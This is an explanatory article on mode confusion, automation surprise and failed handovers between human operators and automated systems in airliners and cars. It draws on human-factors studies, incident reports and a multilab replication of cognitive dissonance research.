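# When operators and automated systems disagree: wrong expectations and failed handovers in aircraft and cars

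## What is a mismatch between operator and automation, and when is it cognitive dissonance?

Autopilots and driving systems now do much of the work of flying an airliner or driving a car, but most still need a person to supervise them and take control when they reach their limits. This person, the operator, may be a pilot, a driver, or the safety driver in a test car. Operators can only supervise a system if they have some idea of what it will do next. Sometimes that idea is wrong, which can lead to anything from a second of puzzlement to a crash. Researchers call this situation "mode confusion", "automation surprise", "cognitive mismatch", "human-automation conflict", or even "cognitive dissonance", and often use these terms interchangeably even though they mean different things.

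### A car that speeds up on the exit ramp

A driver on a motorway has set her adaptive cruise control to 110 km/h. The system holds that speed unless there is a slower vehicle ahead, in which case it slows down and keeps a distance. A lorry ahead is doing 80, so the car is doing 80 too. Just before her exit, the driver presses the button that switches the system off, but not quite hard enough, and it stays on. She steers onto the ramp and expects the car to coast. The lorry carries on along the motorway, the radar no longer detects anything ahead, and the car accelerates towards 110 into the bend. In the manual for its *2009 XLR*, Cadillac warned owners that this kind of acceleration could startle them and even make them lose control, and advised them to disengage the system before an exit ramp.

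What the driver believes about the system, both how it works and what it will do next, is her mental model. Most of hers is sound, since she knows perfectly well what cruise control does. She is wrong only about the mode, meaning the setting in which a system follows one particular set of rules, such as "hold this speed". Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares cockpit modes to those of a universal remote control: someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, the remote is still in TV mode, and the television goes off. In an aircraft, too, similar inputs can have drastically different results in different modes. It takes two parties to produce such an error, according to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*: a user who has lost track of the current setting, and a device that responds differently to the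 same input from one setting to the next. Mode confusion is the belief behind the error. The operator thinks that the system is in one mode when it is in another, or knows the mode and misjudges what it does. (Computer scientists have made this precise enough for software to search for it.)

An expectation mismatch is a difference between what the operator expects the system to do and what it does, whether or not anyone notices. The driver's mismatch begins when her button press fails. For a few seconds, she doesn't notice that the car is holding 80 when she expects it to be slowing down. The automation surprise is the moment she notices, when the car surges.

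Airline pilots have the same problem with more complicated equipment. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked pilots to explain five puzzling events. In one, a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot dials it in and the aircraft climbs. Just as the display shows that the autopilot is about to level off, the controller changes the instruction to an altitude below the one the aircraft is passing through. The pilot dials that in too, but the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off. This happens because the autopilot has already switched to an "altitude capture" mode, in which it does not respond to new inputs. Of the 89 pilots whose answers to this scenario were usable, 44 gave only acceptable explanations and 37 gave no acceptable explanation. Those 37 could not explain equipment that was working as designed,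 even when they were answering a questionnaire rather than flying.

The driver on the ramp now has to take control. A handover is the passing of control from the system to the operator, and the takeover is the operator's part in it (noticing, deciding, acting). Some systems announce a handover with a takeover request, typically a chime and a message asking the operator to take control. Hers did not, because nothing was wrong by its own rules. This was not a silent failure, in which a system fails or reaches a limit without announcing it. Cadillac's manual also has an example of a silent failure. On hills, the cruise control might not detect a vehicle in the lane ahead, and then it cannot warn the driver about it.

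A takeover can prevent harm only if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget and the operator's first control action is the right one. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the failure if there was no request, to that first action. The time budget runs from the same starting point to the last moment when anyone could still prevent the harm.

### Who watches and who acts

How wrong an operator can safely be depends on which tasks the system leaves to her. For cars, this division of tasks is usually described using levels defined by SAE, an engineering standards body. Levels 2 and 3 matter most here.

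At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road throughout. The American motoring association AAA describes such systems in its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) as support "in certain driving situations" that requires the driver to remain fully engaged. AAA adds that many now also work in slow, dense traffic. The driver must act whenever the car does something wrong, with or without a takeover request. Many cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera or sensor to assess whether the driver is attentive and warns her if she is not.

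At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away while those conditions last. She must still respond to a takeover request. If she does not, the car may carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. *Cruise Control Driving Stats and Facts*, a page from SafetyNow, which sells safety training, suggests reading the levels as a list of what the human can stop doing. At Level 2 the hands may briefly leave the wheel but the eyes stay on the road, while Level 3 is "eyes-off". This rule of thumb is useful, but it leaves out silent failures, in which the car does not detect that it has reached its limit. The driver is responsible for catching these at Level 2, but at Level 3 she may properly be reading, which leaves nobody watching for them.

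Aircraft have no such official scale, and they match the car levels only loosely. An airliner on autopilot resembles a Level 2 car because the pilots must monitor it and step in when it does something they did not intend. The closest parallel to Level 3 is the long cruise under the flight management system, the computer that stores the flight plan and flies it. Pilots then have other work to do, and an alarm sounds if the autopilot disconnects. But the similarity is only in what pilots habitually do, since no rule tells both of them that they may stop monitoring. They are also trained professionals who work in pairs, and at cruising height they usually have more time to respond than a driver does.

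However, they have far more modes to keep track of. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, describe this as a drawback of flexibility. When a system offers many ways of doing a task, its supervisor has to know more about it to choose among them, and then has to monitor which one is active and what the automation is doing with it. This adds to the supervisor's work, which the automation was supposed to reduce.

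### Festinger's theory and the 2024 replication

"Cognitive dissonance" comes from a different field, psychology, where Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. The theory deals with cognitions, which include beliefs, attitudes and a person's knowledge of her own behaviour. It holds that when two cognitions conflict, the person feels discomfort and is motivated to get rid of it. She can change one of the cognitions, add a new one that explains the conflict away, or decide that the matter is trivial. The discomfort is essential to the theory, because a person who never considers two contradictory beliefs together has no motive to resolve the contradiction.

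Most of the experimental support for cognitive dissonance comes from induced compliance, in which researchers get people, usually students, to argue for something they oppose and then measure whether their opinion has moved. Students who were free to refuse can't excuse the essay by saying they were told to write it, so they should feel more dissonance than students who had no choice, and bring their opinion further into line with what they wrote. In a typical experiment from 1983, Croyle and Cooper had 30 students write about banning alcohol on campus and found a Cohen's d of 2.40, meaning that the difference between two groups' averages was 2.40 times the spread within them. The experiment had ten people per group, and its effect was far larger than the 0.3 or 0.4 or so that is typical in social psychology.

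Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the procedure in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 participants, of whom 3,822 remained in the main comparison after exclusions. The topic was nearly always a rise in tuition fees. Some students had to write in favour of it, some did so after a reminder that they could refuse, and the rest, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. The theory's main prediction failed, even though the reminder made students feel freer to decline. On a nine-point scale of how free they felt, students who got the reminder before writing for the fee rise averaged 6.50, compared with 4.44 for those who were simply told to write.

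| Average rating | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Freedom to refuse made no difference (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), but arguing against one's own view had a small effect (d = 0.26 compared with the neutral essay).

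The critics' best point was that students in the "told to" group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too, which would spoil the comparison. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and had still counted their results as support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, the great majority with fewer than 25 people per condition. They do not claim to have refuted Festinger, since they tested only one of the theory's procedures.

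For applying the theory to pilots and drivers, the two bottom rows of the table matter more than the argument about choice. People who argued against their own view did feel more uncomfortable and more conflicted, as Festinger proposed. He also proposed that this discomfort drives the change of mind, but among students who were free to refuse and argued for the policy, the more uncomfortable ones supported it less afterwards, not more. Vaidis and colleagues had not designed the study to test this, and they are careful about it. Perhaps the students persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments, which requires no discomfort. So it is fairly safe to say that contradiction feels bad, but much less certain than the textbooks suggest that people revise or defend their beliefs *in order to* stop feeling bad. The study also did not test people who had only seconds to work out what a machine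 was doing.

### How engineers borrowed the word

Engineers have greatly widened the meaning of "dissonance". Vanderhaegen and Carsten (2017), in *Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human-machine systems*, define dissonances as conflicts between knowledge. They draw on Festinger for conflicts within one person and on cindynics, a French school that studies organisational danger, for conflicts between people or groups. Under this definition, there is a dissonance between designers and users if, for example, the designers of a machine judge a remaining risk acceptable and leave its users with no barrier against it and no training for it. A dissonance can also arise between a person and a machine, when the person does not sufficiently understand the machine's intention or strategy, or the machine does not recognise the person's.

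This broad definition lets a safety engineer put every contradiction in a system on one list. Vanderhaegen and Carsten stress that some contradictions do good, because people learn from resolving them. They also adapt from Festinger four ways of handling a contradiction, which range from ignoring it to rebuilding the belief. But discomfort has no fixed role in their account. It can be the dissonance itself, a result of it, or a by-product of detecting or treating it. A cruise control, moreover, cannot feel discomfort, so it has no motive to reduce it. If "dissonance" covers any disagreement between driver and car, then calling something a dissonance no longer predicts what the driver will do about it, and the purpose of the theory was to make that prediction.

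"Cognitive mismatch" is a more modest term than "cognitive dissonance". *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit* (Baxter, Besnard and Riley, 2007) uses it for a disparity between the operator's mental model and how the system is really working. The paper describes flying as a loop in which the pilot reads some of the instruments, forms a view of the aircraft's state and compares it with the state she expected. If the two agree, she repeats the loop; if not, she looks for the problem. Pilots can't read everything, so they watch the few variables that are normally enough, and therefore act on the perceived state rather than the real one.

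Baxter and colleagues then sort mismatches by whether they are real and whether the pilot has detected them. A real mismatch needs to be diagnosed and fixed if the pilot has detected it; if she hasn't, somebody or something needs to point it out. A pilot can also perceive a mismatch where there is none. If she acts on this false alarm, she may create a real mismatch that she does not notice. (The fourth combination, a merely perceived mismatch that goes undetected, cannot exist.) During a false alarm, an operator can feel the discomfort of a contradiction even though her model of the system is correct.

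"Human-automation conflict" treats the two sides more evenly. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines it as a difference between operator and system in observing, interpreting or acting on some variable. (Wen says "human-AI conflict", but counts any control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator as AI.) Observation is the easy part to write down. Let *N* be the normal reading, *A* what the system's sensor reads and *H* what the operator reads. A sensor fault *s* and a cyberattack *c* distort the system's reading, while human error *h* and sabotage *m* distort the operator's:

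*A* = *N* + *s* + *c*

*H* = *N* + *h* + *m*

*A* − *H* = *s* + *c* − *h* − *m*

For interpretation, Wen represents each side's conclusion as a row of numbers, with a one for the category it has settled on and zeros for the rest, then subtracts one row from the other. Any nonzero result is a conflict. Conflicts of action are calculated like conflicts of observation, but with control inputs instead of readings. The driver on the ramp and her car agree about the speed, so there is no conflict of observation. They disagree about whether the cruise control is on (a conflict of interpretation), so the car opens the throttle while she does nothing (a conflict of action).

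The equations also have a weakness. If a sensor reads ten units too high and the operator misreads her own gauge by the same ten units, the difference is zero even though both are wrong. Wen then turns the distance *d* between the two sides into a risk by multiplying the probability of conflict by a severity of e^*d* − 1, but offers no accident data to support that curve and concedes that human interpretation is very hard to quantify. The scheme is more useful as a classification than as a calculation. It allows for the possibility that the machine is wrong, which is easy to forget when a mismatch is defined as a flaw in the pilot's mental model.

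### Unnoticed mismatch, surprise, dissonance

Festinger's term depends on what the operator feels, unlike Baxter's and Wen's. It is therefore useful to keep "dissonance" for Festinger's meaning and to ask, in each case, what stage the operator has reached.

Between the failed button press and the ramp, the driver has an unnoticed mismatch. She wrongly believes the system is off, but she feels no discomfort. This cannot be dissonance, because she holds only one of the two conflicting beliefs and has seen no sign that it is wrong. An unnoticed mismatch prevents a handover from starting. The driver could take control but sees no reason to, and the time budget may run out while she still feels fine.

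Then the car surges and she is surprised. She now has the evidence, but not necessarily the explanation. The usual problem at this point is that she loses a second or two working out what is happening, or is startled into reacting abruptly, which on a bend can be worse than reacting late.

Whether there is any dissonance depends on what she does with the old belief. If she thinks "oh, it's still on", the contradiction ends almost immediately. But she remembers pressing the button, so she may hold on to "I switched it off" and look for another reason the car is speeding up, such as a jammed accelerator or a ramp that is steeper than it looks. She then holds two conflicting beliefs and is defending one of them. The handover can still fail although she is alert and busy, because she is solving the wrong problem. In her case this hardly matters, since a driver who thinks the accelerator has jammed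 would brake, and braking also cancels the cruise control. But an operator's reaction does not always disengage the automation. On the Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994, as Baxter and colleagues recount, pushing on the control yoke did not disconnect the autopilot below 1,500 feet.

There is no sharp line between surprise and dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues call Festinger's theory underspecified, and it includes no minimum time that two beliefs must coexist to count as dissonance. Mismatch and dissonance also don't always occur together. Many mismatches end without anyone noticing them, and a false alarm can cause dissonance when there is no real mismatch.

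Mismatch, surprise and discomfort also leave different evidence. Investigators can often establish a mismatch by comparing the recorded state of the system with what the operator did, and a cockpit voice recording may capture the surprise. No recorder measures discomfort, so anyone who says a crew was in cognitive dissonance is inferring it from the crew's words and actions. A crew that was merely slow to understand might have said and done much the same.

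## How do operators come to expect the wrong thing?

The driver on the exit ramp was wrong about whether her button press had worked, and the rest of her mistake followed from that. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, reason that a pilot who is surprised by the automation must have had either bad information about its current state or a faulty idea of how it works. Both have fairly ordinary causes. Engineers write complicated rules, and the displays show too little of what those rules are doing. Operators relax after the automation has worked well for years. Drivers also pick up ideas about their cars from magazines and acquaintances, and some cars now have two driving systems that seem much alike to the driver.

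### Rules with exceptions

Operators learn a system's behavior mostly through routine use. If the system follows a general rule with a rare exception, they learn the rule but may not encounter the exception until it matters.

In 1997 Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and her colleagues listed six design features that can lead to mode confusion. In a later paper from her group, *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues applied the list to the descent logic of a flight management system based on the MD-11 airliner's. They made up many of the system's details, so their results aren't evidence of flaws in the real aircraft. The examples below come from their study and from the Boeing 737-300.

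| Design feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same input has different results in different modes | During take-off, throttles that the pilot pulls back stay back above 64 knots, but below that speed the autothrottle pushes them forward again |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar situations require different responses | "ADD DRAG" means that the pilot must extend the speed brakes; "REDUCE DRAG" requires nothing from her |
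| Indirect mode change | The system changes mode without a command | An aircraft climbing too steeply to keep its speed drops the climb rate that the pilot selected |
| Lack of feedback | The display does not show what has changed | The aircraft stops descending, but the mode display stays the same |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The system does not accept a command | Late in an approach, the crew selects a new heading and altitude, and the autopilot stays in approach mode |
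| Unintended side effects | An input does more than the operator meant | A pull on the control yoke replaces the active climb mode with another |

In the example of missing feedback, an aircraft is descending along a path calculated by its computer. If it gets more than five knots too fast, the pilot is supposed to extend the speed brakes. If it keeps accelerating and is above the speed limit when it is 750 feet higher than the altitude where that limit applies, the computer changes mode and levels the aircraft off. The descent resumes once the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears on one screen, but the display meant to show the pilot the active mode never changes during this sequence.

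Exceptions like this one usually have a good reason. Here the computer is keeping the aircraft within a speed limit. Removing the exception would also remove that protection, so the pilot has to know about the exception.

### What Boeing 737 pilots had not learned

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examined how well pilots understood the automation on the Boeing 737-300, a "glass cockpit" aircraft in which computer screens and a flight management system replace many of the older instruments. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 answers. About two-thirds of those who answered agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

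Experience helped but did not solve the problem. Of the pilots with less than 1,200 hours of line experience, 79% were still being surprised, compared with fewer than half of the others. Previous experience of another glass cockpit seemed to help even more, though only 19 pilots had it. Of those pilots, 11% reported modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of the rest. The response rate was 15%, and pilots with a good story were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how common they are.

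In 28 reports, pilots were surprised by mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that was too high for the aircraft to hold its speed, so the autopilot switched to a different mode and the rate changed dramatically. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of vertical navigation, in which the computer works out the whole profile of a climb or descent. In 25 of these, the pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what the aircraft would do.

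Nine reports described a descent that failed to start. In one case, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they had not changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they figured out why, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path. The steep descent set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed up to the maximum.

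Pilots come to expect the wrong thing partly because of how they learned the system. Sarter and Woods watched ten crews train for the 737-300 and found that they mastered the basics within about three sessions. The training relied on recipes for particular tasks, which a pilot can follow without knowing why they work. In later sessions, the crews still had trouble with how the parts of the system fitted together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but be unable to apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

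Sarter and Woods then took 20 pilots through a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. The flight was built around the problems from the survey, and the pilots were asked questions during it, such as how they would abort the take-off at about 40 knots. The answer includes disconnecting the autothrottle, for the reason given in the table. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but the flight revealed various gaps in their knowledge that could affect them in an emergency with little time. Sarter and Woods also concluded from the survey and the training sessions that considerable line experience does not remove these difficulties. They later collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority.

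More recent reports suggest that the operator's own earlier input is another source of false expectations. Trippe and Mauro searched the reports that US airline crews filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012 and found 234 automation surprises. Only ten of the surprises were unexpected mode changes. More often, the crew discovered that the aircraft was at the wrong speed or in the wrong place, and in 149 cases it had deviated substantially before they noticed.

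Trippe and Mauro identified what triggered 213 of the surprises. In 140 of these, the pilots had made a mistake in operating the system, and 73 of those mistakes happened while they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. In many reports, the automation did exactly what the pilots had programmed, which was not what they thought they had programmed. Knowing the rules perfectly would not have helped these pilots much, because they were wrong about what they had entered. The low number of mode changes may be an undercount, because Trippe and Mauro classified each event by what surprised the crew, and a mode change that nobody notices may first show up as a wrong altitude.

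### Displays that have to be interpreted

In principle, a pilot can correct a false expectation by looking at the instruments. A line of abbreviations on the main attitude display shows which modes are active and which are armed (ready to become active). But "VNAV", for vertical navigation, does not show that the aircraft is about to level off. To work that out, she has to remember what the mode does and find its target altitude. The panel above the instruments may show one altitude, while a page of the flight computer that is not currently on the screen has another. She then has to know which takes priority.

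Sarter and Woods accept that the cockpit may contain all the necessary data, but they object that finding and combining it takes mental effort, often during a busy climb or descent. A pilot who has no time for this falls back on her mental model. Poor feedback therefore makes her rely more on that model and gives her fewer chances to find out that it is wrong.

In the incident reports, air traffic control noticed the problem before the pilots did in 63% of the 35 surprises in which an aircraft had left its intended course. Controllers could see that the aircraft was heading the wrong way without knowing the autopilot's mode. Pilots were usually the first to notice across all surprises, so the cockpit seems to have been especially poor at showing course deviations.

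Automation can also hide problems from operators. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects. For instance, an autopilot may hold an aircraft straight and level while a growing imbalance requires more and more correction. The heading and altitude that the pilot normally monitors stay steady, so they give her no reason to expect trouble until the autopilot runs out of control movement.

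### What long good service teaches

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is watching the automation. The plant has an automatic controller because the controller does the job better than a person, yet a person is supposed to check that it is working properly.

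Bainbridge saw several difficulties with having operators monitor automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. Operators also won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

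The operator who has to step in is also out of practice, because manual skills and knowledge fade without use. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so seldom have to step in.

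Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment of her own. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, found that the problems she described were still unresolved after more than three decades of research and accident investigations. He also cites Wickens and Kessel, who found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

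An operator who has seen a system handle a thousand situations without help reasonably expects it to handle the next one, and she is usually right. But her experience comes from situations that didn't require her help, so she has learned little about those in which she will have to intervene.

Psychologists call the resulting lack of checking "complacency". In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people a tracking task and a fuel-management task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. But they missed hardly any when monitoring the gauges was their only job.

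*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks spends less time watching the one that automation seems to be handling well. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not prevent it. The researcher Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove the operator was complacent, because even someone who checks each instrument exactly as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often people look with how often they should.

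The first-failure effect fits the same explanation. People generally cope worse with the first failure of a system that has always worked than with later ones, because the first failure changes what they expect. Each participant in an experiment can have only one first failure, so a study that records dozens of failures per person mostly measures people who already know the system can fail. Researchers therefore have less data on pilots and drivers whose systems have never failed, even though they are in the worse position.

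If good automation encourages this kind of reliance, more automation might make failures harder to handle. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this by combining 18 experiments. As the automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These two declines were greatest when the automation chose or carried out actions rather than only analysing information.

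Researchers disagree about how far this applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator, and they argued that results from simpler tasks do not carry over to such work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiments had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Both points have some merit. A professional crew may have ways of staying informed that a lone participant lacks, but an experiment has to let the automation fail to show how people cope with failure. Drivers are usually untrained and alone, unlike a control-room crew, so the nuclear results offer little reassurance about cars.

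### What drivers read and hear

Drivers often have expectations about a system before they use it, and one source is its name. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gave drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without identifying the manufacturers. When the name was "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Since the respondents had little other information, this is good evidence that a name alone can suggest abilities that a system lacks.

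The system's name matters less once people own the car. In 2022 IIHS asked regular users of three partially automated systems whether they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require the driver to watch the road. Super Cruise had the highest figure although its name suggests less automation than "Autopilot", perhaps because it allows hands-free driving on certain roads, which makes the car feel self-driving. The three groups of owners may also have differed in how much they trusted automation before they chose their cars.

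Better instructions do not necessarily correct these ideas. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) took 16 drivers onto a public highway near Gothenburg in a Volvo XC90 that offered both Level 2 and Level 3. The Level 2 system was real, but a second driver hidden in the back simulated Level 3. The participants received written information by email and then detailed instructions in the car. This is probably more instruction than most owners get, since they may never open the manual. The instructions explained that Level 3 worked only on certain roads, in free-flowing traffic and at up to 80 km/h.

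Five of the drivers nevertheless made 37 errors by doing something unnecessary or inappropriate, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. Novakazi and colleagues compared video of each error with what the driver said at the time and in an interview afterwards. They attributed 12 of the errors to expectations from outside the study, such as articles about other automated cars. One participant wanted to use Level 3 in the city because they had read that it worked well there. The researchers attributed another 12 to the drivers' experience with their own cars, all of which had adaptive cruise control, and 11 to general trust in the technology.

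Some drivers made the opposite mistake and trusted the system too little. They believed they remained fully responsible even in Level 3, some because of how they understood the law, and they kept watching the road when they no longer had to. This is safer than trusting the system too much.

### Two levels in one car

The same study recorded 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the 16 drivers. Some drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road in Level 3, as if the system only assisted them. Others thought the Level 2 system was hands-free and let go of the wheel. Only the second mistake leaves a car without proper supervision. One participant kept switching between the two levels while trying to figure out how they differed.

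Novakazi and colleagues attributed 24 of the 25 cases of mode confusion to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. A larger label saying "Level 2" would have done little for many of these drivers, because they didn't know what Level 2 required of them. The researchers tested two displays, one of them a redesign with more explicit cues about the driver's responsibilities. Ten cases occurred with the older display and 15 with the redesign. These counts give no sign that the redesign helped, but there were too few drivers to show that it made things worse.

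Mode confusion can also spoil a handover that the car has properly announced. In two cases, a driver responded to a takeover request in Level 3 by shifting their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that returned control. Both drivers assumed that they had not been holding the wheel correctly. Shifting their hands would have been a sensible response to the hands-off warning in Level 2. Nothing happened because the hidden driver was still in control. In a real car, the driver would have believed that she had dealt with the request when she had not yet taken back control.

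A study of sixteen people on a 45-minute drive can show that these mistakes happen, but not how often owners make them. The researchers also assigned each error to a single cause, although they acknowledge that the causes overlap. Everyone in the study was new to the car, whereas owners have months to learn the difference between its levels. But Novakazi and colleagues cite earlier observations by Wilson and colleagues of drivers who thought a Level 2 system was on when it was off, so the problem isn't limited to this car.

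An owner's knowledge of a car may also go out of date, because manufacturers can change how the car behaves by updating its software. Airline pilots had a similar problem decades ago. During Sarter and Woods's survey, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use on the 737-300, which led to 54 reports of rejected data entries. Most often, pilots tried to enter an altitude restriction for the approach in a format that one version accepted and another did not. The error message, "Invalid Entry", did not help them find the right format. They were often short of time, and some of these cases contributed to altitude violations.

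The pilots at least knew at once that something was wrong. If an update makes a car brake later or take a bend differently, the driver may get no message when the car does so. Unless she has read about the change, she will expect the car to behave as it did before the update.

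## Why do operators cling to a wrong belief when the evidence contradicts it?

Operators usually drop a wrong expectation at the first sign that it is wrong, and it then does little harm, but sometimes they hold on to it for much longer. Suppose a driver on a motorway believes that her Level 2 car is steering itself along the lane, but the steering assistance switched off a minute ago where the lane markings had faded, and she missed the small change on the display. The car begins to drift to the right. To respond properly, she has to notice the drift, work out the cause, give up her belief that the assistance is on, and steer.

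### From the first odd sign to the response

When a car starts to drift out of its lane, the movement is small, and a driver who expects the car to stay in its lane probably needs a stronger sign to notice than one who expects trouble. Her expectation may also distort what she sees. Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, misled participants about their aircraft's bank angle, both in a simulator and in flight, and then asked them to level the wings. The false belief led some to misread the artificial horizon, which showed the correct bank angle, and move the controls the wrong way. They reacted too quickly for shock to explain the error, and some took a considerable time to correct it.

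Once the driver notices the drift, she needs an explanation. A crosswind or a sloping road could account for it, and either is probably more common than steering assistance that has switched off, so it is reasonable for her to suspect the wind first. What happens next depends on how she handles the contradiction. Vanderhaegen and Carsten list four ways of handling one, and the table applies them to her case.

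| Way of handling it | What happens to the old belief | What the driver thinks | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | It stays as it was | "The car is steering" | Nothing |
| Add a justification | It stays, with a new belief to protect it | "It's steering, but the crosswind is strong" | Waits for the car to correct itself |
| Play it down | It stays, and the evidence counts for less | "It always wanders a little" | Waits, perhaps watching more closely |
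| Revise the belief | It gives way to a new one | "The assistance is off" | Steers |

Vanderhaegen and Carsten give the example of a worker who intervenes on a printing press while it is running at high speed. When someone tells him that this is dangerous, he can stop, or he can answer that nobody has proved it, that he likes taking risks, or that the chance of an accident is one in a billion. He can take as long as he likes to decide, whereas the driver has a few seconds.

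The list does not predict which of these a person will choose, but Vanderhaegen and Carsten argue that people accept a contradiction less readily if dealing with it requires difficult learning. The driver only has to learn that a function is off, while a pilot who has misunderstood a whole mode has much more to relearn. Revising the belief is also sometimes wrong, as when a gust really did push the car and the driver correctly blames the wind.

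People can be slow to revise a belief even when they have no reason to defend it. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which participants had to work out a card-sorting rule from feedback, then adapt when the rule changed. Those who had just done a mentally tiring exercise took longer to adapt, though presumably none of them cared about the old rule. A tired driver may likewise stick to her first explanation simply because replacing it takes effort.

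Operators may know the right response and still not carry it out. In another of Landman's experiments, 20 pilots had refresher training in recovering from an upset, in which an aircraft departs from its normal attitude, just before they faced one in the simulator. They followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the upset was unexpected. The procedure required them to reduce the load on the wings before rolling level, but none of them waited to roll, even when they expected the upset.

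The operator's action also changes the evidence. As Wen points out, any difference between what the operator and the system do shows up in what they observe next. If the driver blames the wind and nudges the wheel, the car returns to the middle of the lane, where it would be if the assistance were working. Her correction removes the sign that something was wrong, so she can go on believing that the car is steering itself until it drifts again.

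### Startle, surprise and the search for a new explanation

After the loss of Air France 447 in 2009 and other accidents, investigators concluded that startle and surprise can severely disrupt a pilot's response. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*. Startle is a fast, sometimes reflexive reaction to something threatening, such as a sudden bang, in which the person flinches and her heart pounds. Surprise occurs when she observes something that does not fit her expectations and that she cannot immediately explain.

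Startle and surprise can occur separately. A thunderclap may startle a pilot without surprising her much if the forecast mentioned storms. A display that quietly goes blank is surprising but hardly startling. Pilots seem to report surprise more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites a count of 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle in American incident reports from 1994 to 2013.

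Landman and colleagues base their model on what they call a frame, which is stored knowledge of how a situation works, what will happen next and what to do about it. A frame is similar to a mental model, but it also includes how to respond. The operator perceives something, interprets it using her frame, acts, and perceives the result. Results that fit the frame strengthen it. A result that doesn't fit surprises her only if it crosses some threshold, so she can easily miss a faint sign of something she considers unlikely.

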